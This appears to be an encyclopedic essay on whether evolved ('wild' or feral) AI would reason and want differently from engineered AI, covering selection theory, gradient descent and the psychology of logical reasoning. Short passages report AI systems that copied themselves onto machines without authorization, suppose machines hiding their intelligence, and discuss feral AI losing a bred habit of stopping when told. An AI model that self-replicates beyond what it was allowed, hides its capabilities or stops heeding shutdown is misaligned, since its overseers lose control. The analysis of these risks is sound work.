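# Wild and engineered AI: whether evolved machines would reason and want differently

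## What "wild" AI means

Wild AI is artificial intelligence whose versions survive and multiply without people selecting them. In his talk *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2019) contrasted it with "domesticated" AI, meaning the products that companies try to sell. Dyson, who calls himself a naturalist, said that only the wild kind interested him.

Many early AI researchers wrote down the rules their programs followed. The builders of current systems mostly set up an automatic search and keep whatever scores well, so nobody has written down how the result works. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that AI able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends.

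Dyson's short, anecdotal talk combines three claims that need separate answers. The first is that wild AI would not think by formal logic, a system of explicit rules for drawing conclusions from premises based only on their form. Dyson recalled the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam asking a room of colleagues what made them so sure that mathematical logic matches the way people think. The second is that wild AI would want different things. Dyson never quite states this, but he did say that the test of an intelligent machine is whether it is intelligent enough to hide its intelligence, which suggests a machine with something to gain by hiding. When Caroline Jones, an audience member, asked whether he was recommending faith in the "self-organizing benignity" of AI, he said no, and that he was more suspicious than Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. The third claim is about control. Dyson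 holds that much of the world's computing has become analog, and that such systems contain no program in which an engineer could change one bit and get a different outcome.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A shepherd can predict fairly well what a sheepdog will do with sheep while knowing nothing about the inside of its brain. A program that reasons by strict logic can pursue a goal that nobody wanted if its programmer stated the goal badly. The word "wild" can also mean either that nobody specified a system's inner workings or that nobody chooses which versions of it survive. Only the first is true of today's language models, since people choose which of them survive.

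### One program in five forms

Engineered AI is any system whose designers specified how it works. For example, the programmer of an email sorter might write a rule that moves a message to the junk folder if the subject line offers a prize and the sender is not in the address book. One branch, logic-based AI, stores knowledge as logical sentences and reasons by deriving new ones from them. A logic-based sorter might hold the sentences "every message from a colleague is wanted" and "Ana is a colleague", and derive that a message from Ana is wanted. If it misfiles a message, the programmer can trace the derivation back to the faulty sentence and change it.

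To make a trained sorter, a company might collect a million messages that people have already marked as wanted or unwanted. It then uses a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic search adjusts the weights until the network sorts the messages as people did. People choose this measure of success, but the search determines how the network meets it. The network contains no written rule such as "prize offers are suspicious" for an engineer to edit, so an engineer who wants to correct a mistake will usually train the network further.

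The sorter becomes bred AI once people make variants of it and decide which ones to copy. The company might train twenty versions, try them on its own staff, and build next year's sorter from the two that staff found least annoying. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich call such AI domesticated, using the criterion from biology that people have domesticated a population if they control its reproduction. House cats are a doubtful case, since most choose their own mates. Domesticated AI need not be tame. An army that keeps whichever targeting system is most lethal is breeding AI, and so is a gang of fraudsters that keeps whichever sorter lets the most fraud through.

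Now suppose one version of the sorter becomes able to copy itself onto other mail servers, and the copies differ a little. Administrators delete the copies that clog a server, while the ones they overlook stay and multiply. This sorter has gone feral, because nobody chooses which copies will reproduce any more. The administrators still influence which copies survive, as a farmer who shoots foxes influences which foxes survive, but they are trying to get rid of them all.

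A mail sorter with no bred ancestors is harder to picture. Someone would have to release a few lines of code that only copied themselves, with occasional errors. After a great many generations, some descendants would have to start sorting mail because doing so got them more memory or processor time. No such sorter exists, and the nearest real thing is probably Tierra, which Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describes as a digital soup of self-copying programs that compete for memory and processing time, safely inside a closed environment.

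Feral AI is a kind of wild AI because nobody chooses which systems survive, but it descends from AI that people bred. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay compared it to feral dogs. Unlike wolves, feral dogs descend from animals whose breeding people controlled, and they still have short jaws and slightly curled tails and are more likely to lick a person than to bite one. The reader concluded that AI could be feral but never wild in the way wolves are, and that AI bred for docility would keep much of that docility after escaping.

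The forecast about ancestry is probably right for any capable AI, because the capable systems that might escape are ones that people made. But it is weaker grounds for comfort, because a feral lineage may not keep the traits it was bred with. How long they last depends on whether they help or hinder copying, and on how many generations pass. Dogs need months to produce a litter, while a program may need only minutes to copy itself, so a bred habit of stopping when an administrator says so could disappear much sooner than a short jaw would in feral dogs.

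Other writers distinguish bred from wild AI in nearly the same way. Müller and colleagues separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Within computer science, *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) classes evolutionary algorithms, in which a central program scores every individual in synchronized rounds and keeps the population at a constant size, as artificial selection. It classes self-replicating programs, whose numbers rise and fall with births and deaths, as natural selection.

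Models that anyone can download, alter and pass on are hard to classify. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because so many users, hobbyists and competitors shape which versions spread. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, since medieval crop varieties and dog breeds also came from countless decisions, many of them unconscious, by thousands of people. Under the definition, Boudry seems right as long as each copy exists because some person wanted it. The answer is less clear once programs do much of the copying on people's behalf. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the distinction still lacks measurable thresholds, without which a regulator could not say when a particular deployment had become wild.

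### What natural selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument for evolution by natural selection to three conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation). These differences must lead some to survive and reproduce more than others (differential fitness). And offspring must tend to resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). The feral sorter meets all three if its copies vary, if some variants get copied more than others, and if the copies of a frequently copied variant are also copied frequently.

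The conditions for selection don't require genes or even life. Lewontin pointed out that they don't specify how inheritance works or require competition for scarce resources. Selection occurs between two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use, as long as one divides faster. He also described experiments in which the biologist Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them. Copying errors produced variants, including one that resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. If both kept up their slower rates for an hour, one resistant molecule would leave roughly 40,000 times as many copies as one ordinary molecule. These molecules evolved without wanting anything, so the fact that an AI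 evolves does not by itself show that it wants to survive.

Variation is the condition for evolution that software most easily fails to meet. Boudry and Friederich observe that most computer viruses multiply without any source of mutation. A sorter that spread by copying itself perfectly would be out of control without evolving.

Philosophers have found gaps in Lewontin's wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a counterexample in which two variants leave the same number of offspring on average, but one reproduces twice as fast. The faster variant takes over, even though the two are equally fit if fitness means offspring per individual. This gap may matter more for programs than for organisms, because programs can differ enormously in how quickly they copy themselves. For AI, it is therefore safer to define fitness as the number of copies or descendants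 a variant leaves over a given time, for whatever reason.

The conditions also don't specify who or what does the selecting. Wolves, shaped by natural selection, meet them, and so do cocker spaniels, shaped by breeders. Boudry and Friederich stress this because it means that proving AI meets Lewontin's conditions doesn't show which traits will spread. Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", whereas nature selects for the good of the creature itself. Boudry and Friederich add that AI development is at best a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, because engineers foresee some of the effects of a change before they make it, sometimes replace a whole design at once, and borrow ideas from rival lineages. Whether any kind of selection would make AI selfish is a separate dispute.

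### Gradient descent and natural selection

Gradient descent is the search that trains most neural networks. It starts with a network whose weights are more or less random. The network classifies a batch of messages, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. All the weights then change at once, each by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, each weight *x* becomes *x* − α · ∂*U*/∂*x*, where *U* is the loss, ∂*U*/∂*x* is its slope for that weight, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the slope is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.002. The cycle repeats a great many times, each time with another batch.

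Training resembles natural selection in that both act on a system's results, regardless of how the system produces them. If two settings of the weights give the same verdicts on every message, they have the same loss, however differently they work inside. The mathematics is also similar, because a population under selection climbs a slope of fitness much as a network in training descends a slope of loss. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points to an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s, Δz̄ = *G* ∇ln *W̄*. The change in a population's average traits equals the heritable variation available (*G*) multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of average fitness.

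Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a tighter link in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Their procedure adds a small random number, a "mutation", to every weight of a network and checks the loss, without ever computing a slope. It keeps any mutation that doesn't raise the loss, and keeps one that does with a probability that shrinks as the increase in loss grows. In the limit of very small mutations, the network's path, averaged over many runs, is the same as under gradient descent. In simulations, the match also appeared with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

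This result does not make training a case of natural selection. Whitelam and colleagues stress that it requires only one network, not a population, and that more elaborate evolutionary methods, with communicating populations or changing network structures, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Under Lewontin's conditions, a single network that nobody copies cannot undergo natural selection, because it has no rivals or offspring. Gradient descent is also directed, since each step follows a computed slope, whereas mutations in nature arise regardless of whether they are useful. People also choose the loss, so training would not favor a change in the weights that made a sorter better at getting itself copied unless the change also improved its sorting.

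A looser definition would include training. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Rudy Arthur (2026) proposes a wider category, cumulative selection, in which a system varies at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the recent ones. He illustrates it with a combination lock that has 23 lettered wheels. Guessing whole combinations at one per second would take about 10²⁵ years to find a given phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and nothing reproduces. Natural selection is a special case of cumulative selection, and Arthur counts neural networks as another example.

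If selection means that variants which get copied more often become more common, then gradient descent is not selection, and some findings about evolution apply to it better than others. Findings that depend on judgement by results may well hold for trained networks, but those that depend on competition to leave descendants are harder to apply, because training has no obvious counterpart to that competition.

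### Where today's models stand

Today's leading language models are products of both training and selection. Gradient descent finds their weights. Their makers then compare candidate versions, drop most of them, release a few and build successors on what worked. Users also influence which models succeed by moving to the ones they like, though few of them intend to shape the next generation. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for the similar way people change a breed merely by keeping the animals they prefer.

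Breeding models is faster than breeding dogs in one respect, because a copied network keeps everything it learned in training, while a puppy inherits none of its parents' training. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist who thought that animals pass on acquired traits. In their mathematical model, purely Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if well-adapted individuals are rare at the start. With inherited learning, the time no longer depends on how rare they are, because every lineage can improve by itself.

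Boudry and Friederich judged that AI was still fully domesticated because GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly varied copies of itself. In his later essay, Boudry held to this view even for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code, because tests set by people largely determine which agents produce offspring. The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments on copying. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite some in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security holes to copy themselves onto machines without authorization. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". To evolve in the wild, a population of such copies would still have to vary, pass on its variations and last for many generations with nobody choosing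 among them.

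## Whether human thought follows formal logic

Dyson quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam as asking, "What makes you so sure that mathematical logic corresponds to the way we think?" Ulam was born in Poland and worked on set theory, then on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. Dyson dated the question to a meeting of mathematicians 34 years before Dyson's talk, which would be 1985, but Ulam died in 1984 (*Stanislaw Ulam 1909-1984*, memorial issue of Los Alamos Science, 1987).

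The question comes from *The barrier of meaning* (Rota, 1997), a memoir by Ulam's friend Gian-Carlo Rota, a mathematician and philosopher at MIT. In Rota's account, Ulam asks him the question during a private conversation about AI. The memoir first appeared in the proceedings of a May 1985 conference at Los Alamos, which probably explains Dyson's date.

In Rota's telling, Ulam thought that logic captured only a few of the ways people think and that mathematicians should extend it. People see a piece of metal *as* a key, for instance, and Ulam wanted someone to give the word "as" the precision that logicians had given "and", "or" and "not". Dyson used the question to support his view that the brain is not fundamentally logical, although Ulam did not want to abandon logic.

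Rota wrote the memoir after Ulam's death, so some of the wording may be Rota's. In it, Ulam asks whether a bridge would fall down if someone found a contradiction in set theory. In a 1985 interview about AI with the physicist David Sharp, Rota presented the bridge question as an old anecdote about Frank Ramsey and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Still, the idea behind the question seems to be Ulam's, because the interview credits him with the example of the key and an earlier record shows him working on the same problem.

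*Conversations* (Ulam and Rota, 1987) is a set of talks that Ulam's wife Françoise recorded in the 1970s. In January 1974 the two men tried to define the word "but". Standard logic treats "A but B" as equivalent to "A and B", because each is true exactly when A and B are both true. Ulam objected that the meanings are entirely different. The two concluded that a speaker uses "but" when something that listeners expect to find in one set belongs instead to another set close by. "The snail is not an insect, but it is still an animal" fits this pattern. "The pencil is long but it is black" sounds wrong because length and color are unrelated.

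Logicians can reply, using an idea the philosopher Paul Grice developed in "Logic and Conversation" (1975), that a speaker can hint at something without making the truth of the sentence depend on it. A speaker who says "but" hints at a contrast in this way. If Grice is right, the example of "but" shows that logic leaves out part of what people communicate, not that they reason illogically.

In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann questioned whether the brain itself uses the language of mathematics. Nerve cells represent a quantity by how frequently they send pulses. Von Neumann estimated that this code is precise to two or three decimal digits, compared with ten or twelve in the computers of his day. Small errors grow as a calculation gets longer, so a machine this imprecise cannot carry out the long chains of steps that mathematics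 requires. He inferred that the brain must use shorter chains and a different kind of language, and that the mathematics people talk may be a secondary language built on the one their nervous system uses.

This argument concerns the brain's machinery, which can support very different styles of thought. Ulam recalled that most mathematicians seemed to work from geometrical or almost tactile pictures, whereas von Neumann "gave the impression of operating sequentially by formal deductions". So at least one brain with imprecise, statistical parts reasoned formally. Dyson allowed for this when he called logic a "higher-level symptom". The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was in his audience, found it remarkable that computers modeled on the thin layer of thought that people can put into words could do so much, including processing images. Whether that layer follows logic is a question about how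 people reason, and it cannot be settled by knowing what code neurons use.

### The logic-based program in AI

The most ambitious attempt to treat thought as logic came from John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. In "Programs with Common Sense" (1959), he proposed a logic-based program called the advice taker, which would decide what to do by deduction. His example was a person at a desk who wants to get to the airport. In slightly simplified form, the program would hold these sentences:

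- I am at the desk.
- The desk is at home.
- The car is at home.
- Home is walkable.
- If a place is walkable, two things are at that place, and I am at one of them, then I can walk from that one to the other.

The last sentence is a general rule. If we substitute "home" for the place, "the desk" for the thing I am at and "the car" for the other thing, each of the rule's conditions matches a stored sentence. The program can then conclude that I can walk from the desk to the car. A similar rule about driving lets it conclude that I can drive from home to the airport. McCarthy's design was attractive because anyone could improve the program's behavior by giving it a new fact, without rewriting the program.

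After the person walks to the car, the desk is obviously still at home, but that doesn't follow from any of the sentences above, which describe the situation before the walk. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. While trying to prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add an assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A programmer might need a separate sentence for each pairing of an action with a fact that could change. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is up to 100,000 sentences, nearly all stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

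The obvious remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic, the standard kind in textbooks, cannot fully capture this rule because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. But a program that assumes the desk is still at home must withdraw that conclusion when it is told that movers came. McCarthy and others therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

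Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott (1987) described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a man called Fred. The natural conclusion is that Fred dies, but the logics they examined equally allowed a story in which the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and Fred lives, because each story contains just one departure from the normal course of things. Later researchers found formal systems that handle this and many similar cases, so the frame problem in its narrow, technical sense has solutions. But it is still hard to decide which of a million stored facts matter in a given situation.

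### The critics of logic-based AI

Marvin Minsky criticized the logic-based approach in an appendix to "A Framework for Representing Knowledge" (1974). He objected in particular to monotonicity, which means that new axioms can add conclusions but never remove any, so a programmer has no direct way to tell the system what it should not conclude. He also denied that an intelligent system needs to be consistent, since no person is. He proposed storing knowledge in "frames", outlines of familiar situations, such as a child's birthday party, with default details that the particular case can overrule. Hayes replied in 1979 that frames were mostly ordinary logic in a new notation. He had a point about the notation, but his reply left open how a program should use the defaults.

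McDermott's criticism hurt more because he had belonged to the logic-based AI movement. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), he argued that writing down everyday knowledge as axioms before deciding what program will use them makes sense only if much of thinking is deduction, and he had come to believe that it isn't. A doctor who infers measles from a rash isn't deducing it, since other diseases also cause rashes. Someone planning a trip chooses among possible routes, none of which follows from the premises. On his account, the slow progress of logic-based AI was to be expected.

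In a passage quoted in *Out of Their Minds*, McCarthy admitted that efforts to express facts about the world in logic had never progressed quickly. He suspected that people find many facts about their own thinking hard to formulate, though the same facts seem obvious once someone points them out. This would explain the slow progress even if McDermott were wrong, because a person could use knowledge in logical form without being able to report it.

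Rota and Sharp doubted that writing down more facts would be enough. A child who sees people walk out of an airport gate can tell that they are arriving, though nothing about their movements distinguishes arriving from walking. Likewise, nobody can learn what a key is for by analyzing its metal. Sharp noted that the better a doctor is, the harder it is to turn their diagnoses into rules. Rota concluded that formal logic, once thought to represent human reasoning, was "just another flight from reality".

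The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted to build robots that didn't rely on stored descriptions of the world. "Intelligence Without Representation" (1991) described robots built in layers, each connecting sensors fairly directly to movement. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No part of the robot used a model of the room to plan. Brooks also argued that moving and sensing in a changing world must have been the hard part of intelligence to evolve, because single-celled life is about 3.5 billion years old, whereas writing and expert knowledge are at most a few thousand. The inference is shaky, since writing and expert knowledge may have appeared late because they were hard to develop.

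Brooks's insect-like robots did not develop into machines that could plan or discuss a journey. Trained language models can do both, and they also distinguish arriving from walking and use "but" correctly. Rota and Sharp had said that grasping context would take "a new idea that is yet to come". In practice, it took training very large networks on text, without anyone writing down the rules. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020), a report on a workshop named after Rota's phrase, still described trained systems as brittle and poor at forming abstractions, a judgement that soon became outdated. The report's caution about the word "understanding" has held up better. The participants could not define it and listed things that tend to accompany it, such as causal models of the world and the ability to seek out missing information.

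The history of AI is only indirect evidence against the view that human thought follows formal logic. Engineers failed to write down common sense as axioms, but people might still store it that way. A working example would have been the best evidence for the logical view, and engineers did not produce one.

### Harman on implication and belief

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that even if people knew all the rules of logic, they would still not know how to reason. He began by distinguishing implication from inference. Implication is a relation among statements. For example, *p* and "if *p* then *q*" together imply *q*, whatever anyone thinks about them. Inference, in Harman's sense, is the act of changing one's beliefs.

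Logic can show that a person's beliefs cannot all be true, but it doesn't determine which one to give up. In Harman's example, Mary believes that if she looks in the cupboard, she will see a box of Cheerios. She also believes, correctly, that she is now looking in the cupboard. These two beliefs imply that she sees a box of Cheerios, but she sees none. Accepting the conclusion would be absurd, so she gives up the first belief.

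Harman adds that nobody should believe everything their beliefs imply. The belief that it is raining, for example, implies that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and any other statement could replace the one about the moon. A mind that drew all these conclusions would fill up with useless ones. It also isn't always wise to remove a contradiction at once. A person who finds that their beliefs conflict, and can't yet see where the mistake lies, may do best to keep them and avoid using the doubtful ones. Classical logic allows any statement to be derived from a contradiction, but no sensible person with conflicting beliefs would start inferring arbitrary statements from them.

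Defenders of logic as a guide to thought have tried to restate the guidance so that it handles these cases. A natural repair is to forbid believing *p* and "if *p* then *q*" while rejecting *q*. Mary can comply by changing any of the three attitudes, which resolves the cupboard case, but the repair doesn't help with a woman who has written a long book. She believes each statement in it because she checked them all, yet she also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Her beliefs can't all be true, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

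Hartry Field's "What Is the Normative Role of Logic?" (2009) replaces belief with degrees of confidence to deal with the author who believes each of her statements but expects a mistake among them. If some premises together imply a conclusion, a person's doubt about the conclusion should not exceed the sum of their doubts about the premises. An author who is 99.5 percent sure of each of 100 statements has doubts that add up to 50 percent, so she should be at least 50 percent sure that all of them are true. With 300 such statements, the doubts add up to 150 percent and the rule sets no minimum, so she can expect a mistake. This seems the best available answer to Harman. Logic keeps a role in good reasoning by limiting which combinations of confidence make sense, but the thinker still has to decide how to move between them.

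### What people do with deductive problems

In 1966 Peter Wason, a psychologist in London, devised the most famous test of human deduction. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, lie on a table showing E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to turn over only the cards needed to test the rule.

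The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 doesn't matter, because the rule doesn't require even numbers to have vowels behind them. Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970) pooled the results of four experiments with 128 people. Of these, 59 had chosen the equivalents of E and 4, 42 had chosen only the equivalent of E, and five had given the right answer.

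Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) gave students in Florida two problems with the same logic, one about drinking and one about letters and numbers. In the drinking problem, students imagined being a police officer enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Four cards each showed a person's drink or age: beer, Coke, 22 and 16. About 73 percent of the students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none of them solved the version with letters and numbers. If people solved both problems by applying a rule to the form of the sentence, they should have done about equally well on each.

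Belief can also override form. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983) gave people short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed necessarily. Here is one of them: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, as any coffee drinker knows, but it does not follow. The premises would still hold in a world where cigarettes were the only addictive things, provided that some harmless cigarettes were cheap. The researchers varied whether the conclusion followed (validity) and whether people would find it believable. Across three experiments, participants accepted these shares of the conclusions:

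| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability raised it by 47. So people responded to logical form even when they had no training in it, but they responded more to whether they agreed with the conclusion. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit (2010) later argued that belief mostly makes people readier to say "valid" and hardly affects how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. If they are right, people reason somewhat more logically than the table suggests.

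Ruth Byrne's 1989 experiment is the most direct test of monotonicity. She told participants that if a certain woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that the woman has an essay to write. Of those who saw only these premises, 96 percent concluded that she would study late. This inference is modus ponens, the step from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*, and is one of the most basic in deduction. Other participants were also told that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library, and only 38 percent of them drew the conclusion. In classical logic the extra premise makes no difference, because the original two still imply that she will study late.

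When Byrne instead added that the woman will also study late if she has a textbook to read, the rate of modus ponens stayed at 96 percent, but a common fallacy became much rarer. Told that the woman was studying late, 71 percent of participants with the simple premises inferred that she had an essay to write, but only 13 percent did when the textbook premise was added. Both extra premises changed which circumstances people thought of, and in both cases people reasoned sensibly about those circumstances.

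### Rival explanations

Some psychologists, Lance Rips and Martin Braine among others, take the near-perfect score on simple modus ponens as evidence of a "mental logic", a small set of deduction rules that people apply automatically. On this view, people fail the card task because choosing the 7 takes several steps in a row, and the mind has no single rule that covers them. Byrne's participants still accepted modus ponens, but the remark about the library's hours made them doubt the premise that an essay is enough to keep the woman there, and nobody has to draw conclusions from a premise they doubt. The weakness of the theory is that it leaves much of the explanation to a stage of interpretation that the deduction rules don't describe.

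According to Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason by imagining the possibilities that fit the premises, not by applying formal rules, and they accept a conclusion that holds in every possibility they imagine. To save effort, they picture what is true in each possibility and tend to leave out what is false, so they should make predictable mistakes. Suppose that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true: there is a king or an ace or both; there is a queen or an ace or both; there is a jack or a ten or both. Asked whether there can be an ace, almost everybody says yes. The correct answer is no, because an ace would make the first two statements both true. The theory's developers looked for such illusions because it predicted them, and finding them is strong evidence in its favor.

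Leda Cosmides (1989) explained the drinking-age result by evolution. She argued that humans have long exchanged favors, and that natural selection gave them a specialized ability to spot people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. She invented a tribe with the rule that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. About three quarters of her participants chose the right cards, although the rule was new to them. She then reversed the rule, so that it became "If a man has a tattoo on his face, he eats cassava root." Most people still picked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Those cards would expose a cheat, but they are logically wrong for the reversed rule.

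The reversed rule is good evidence that people were not following logical form. The case for a specialized cheater detector is weaker. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995) got participants to score well on rules unrelated to cheating by making the possible counterexample easy to think of. Jerry Fodor (2000) pointed out that the versions also set different tasks. In the bar version, the drinking law applies whatever the cards show, and the participant looks for people breaking it. In the version with letters and numbers, the participant has to find out whether the rule is true.

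Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994) questioned whether the usual answer to Wason's task is a mistake. Outside the laboratory, people test rules such as "if you eat tripe, you get ill" by looking for informative evidence. Suppose that 10 percent of people eat tripe, 20 percent get ill, and tripe is equally likely to always cause illness or to have nothing to do with it. Questioning someone who is well (the counterpart of the 7) will usually reveal that they ate no tripe, which is likely whether the rule is true or false. Questioning someone who is ill (the counterpart of the 4) is more informative, because half of ill people would have eaten tripe if the rule were true and only a tenth if it were false. Questioning a tripe eater reduces uncertainty by about 0.61 bits on average, compared with 0.15 for an ill person, 0.05 for a well person and 0.01 for someone who ate no tripe. The popular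 choice of E and 4 corresponds to the two most informative people to question.

Their account assumes that both properties in the rule are rare. This is true of most things people make rules about, but not of vowels and even numbers on four cards, so participants would have to be applying a habit from everyday life. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues (1999) tested the account by teaching people how common the properties were, and found that participants' choices did not shift as the theory predicted. The account still shows that departing from the logician's answer can be a good policy. When selection would favor such policies is a question for evolutionary theory.

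Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen defended logic on different grounds in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008). They argued that people have to work out what a sentence means before they can reason from it. Many of the participants they interviewed about the card task were unsure whether the rule allowed exceptions. On their analysis, people read the sentence about the essay as "if she has an essay to write, and nothing unusual is going on, she will study late". The second conditional makes them think of something unusual, a closed library, so they don't draw the conclusion. A non-monotonic logic of the family that McCarthy helped to start captures this reasoning. Stenning and van Lambalgen also showed how a neural network could carry it out.

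If they are right, Byrne's 38 percent result refutes classical logic as a description of how people reason, but not formal logic in the wider sense, because their system also has explicit rules that depend only on form. But researchers can fit a great many results by choosing the interpretation afterwards, so the theory needs independent evidence of how each participant read the sentence. No rival theory has been generally accepted. Sangeet Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) compared twelve theories of syllogisms with data from six studies and judged all of them inadequate, including those based on mental models.

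### Content effects in language models

Language models offer a further test because they learned to handle arguments without anyone giving them rules of deduction. In "Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks" (first released in 2022, published in 2024), Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the classic experiments on several models. They wrote new problems so that the models could not recall the published answers. The models judged syllogisms more accurately when the logical answer was also the believable one. On the card task, they did better with realistic rules, such as one requiring skydivers to have parachutes, than with arbitrary ones.

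Newer models make far fewer such errors on short problems, particularly when they write out intermediate steps before answering. But a correct answer to Wason's original puzzle is weak evidence of reasoning, since the solution appears in many textbooks. Mitchell describes a similar difficulty with the Winograd schemas, questions that researchers designed to rule out shortcuts. The questions contained statistical cues that let models score well without what people would usually call understanding.

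Recent research has therefore looked inside the models. "How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility" (Leonardo Bertolazzi, Sandro Pezzelle and Raffaella Bernardi, 2025) found that the patterns of internal activity that went with valid arguments and with plausible statements pointed in similar directions. Adding the plausibility pattern to a model's activity made it more likely to call an argument valid, and models whose two patterns were more closely aligned had larger content effects. Marco Valentino and colleagues (2025) used similar interventions to reduce the bias, and improved accuracy on formal reasoning by up to 15 percentage points. The problem was still open in 2026, when SemEval, a yearly competition in language processing, included a task on separating validity from content.

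Language models may share the human bias toward plausible conclusions because they learned from text written by people who have it. Another possible explanation is that the bias is useful to both. Plausible conclusions are usually true, so any system that has to judge arguments quickly will do better if it gives some weight to plausibility, whether it learned to do so through training or experience. Existing experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, because nobody has trained a comparable model on text free of human reasoning errors. They do show that a trained system can become good at argument without separating logical form from content as McCarthy's design would have done.

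### Four jobs for logic

Ulam's question was about describing thought, and the experiments are mainly evidence about that. Classical logic describes part of human thought, since people almost always accept simple modus ponens and notice validity even when it conflicts with their beliefs. But it fails as a general description, because people's answers change with the content of a problem even when its form stays the same, and because people withdraw conclusions when premises are added. Given these results, Rota's claim in *What "is" Mathematics?* that logical reasoning has become "totally divorced from actual reasoning" is too strong.

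Logic can also serve as a standard for how people ought to think. People's reasoning mistakes cannot refute such a standard, just as errors in addition cannot refute arithmetic. Harman's cupboard example and Field's limits on confidence suggest that the standard is real but does not settle most decisions.

Whether logic is a good language for designing machines is an engineering question. Birds and aircraft obey the same aerodynamics, but airplanes don't flap, and Sharp remarked that Boeing would learn little from numerical studies of feathers. McCarthy's program could have worked even if no human thought in formal logic. It mostly didn't work for common sense, but logic does very well for databases and for verifying computer chips. Rota himself thought it no accident that formal logic is used daily in computer science.

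People can use logic to check a result regardless of how it was reached. Ulam liked to recall a remark from the last letter of the mathematician Évariste Galois, that mathematicians' publications conceal how they obtained their results. A proof found by guesswork, pictures or a trained network is valid if every step follows, and a computer can now check the steps. An AI could therefore reason illogically and still produce valid proofs.

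## Whether natural selection favours logical reasoning

Some of the ways people depart from classical logic may be good policies. Whether selection would produce similar departures in wild AI depends on what kind of reasoning helps a creature or program leave descendants.

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known argument that selection favors good reasoning. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), he wrote that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Induction means expecting new cases to resemble old ones. An animal that fell ill after eating a bitter berry and then expected the next one to be nourishing would not live long. Quine adds, in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), that selection presumably also produced our sense of which things are similar, insofar as it lets us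 make simple, accurate predictions. Science later replaces this animal sense of similarity with better standards.

Quine's argument is about induction, and no rule of deduction implies that the next berry will be like the last one. The argument also rules out only creatures that are wrong nearly all the time about things that matter. Stephen Stich objected in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that selection can favor a way of thinking that is usually wrong if its mistakes do little harm. Suppose that one unfamiliar berry in twenty is deadly and that skipping a safe one means missing only a small meal. An animal that treats every unfamiliar berry as poisonous is wrong 95 percent of the time, but it will probably outlive one that treats them all as safe.

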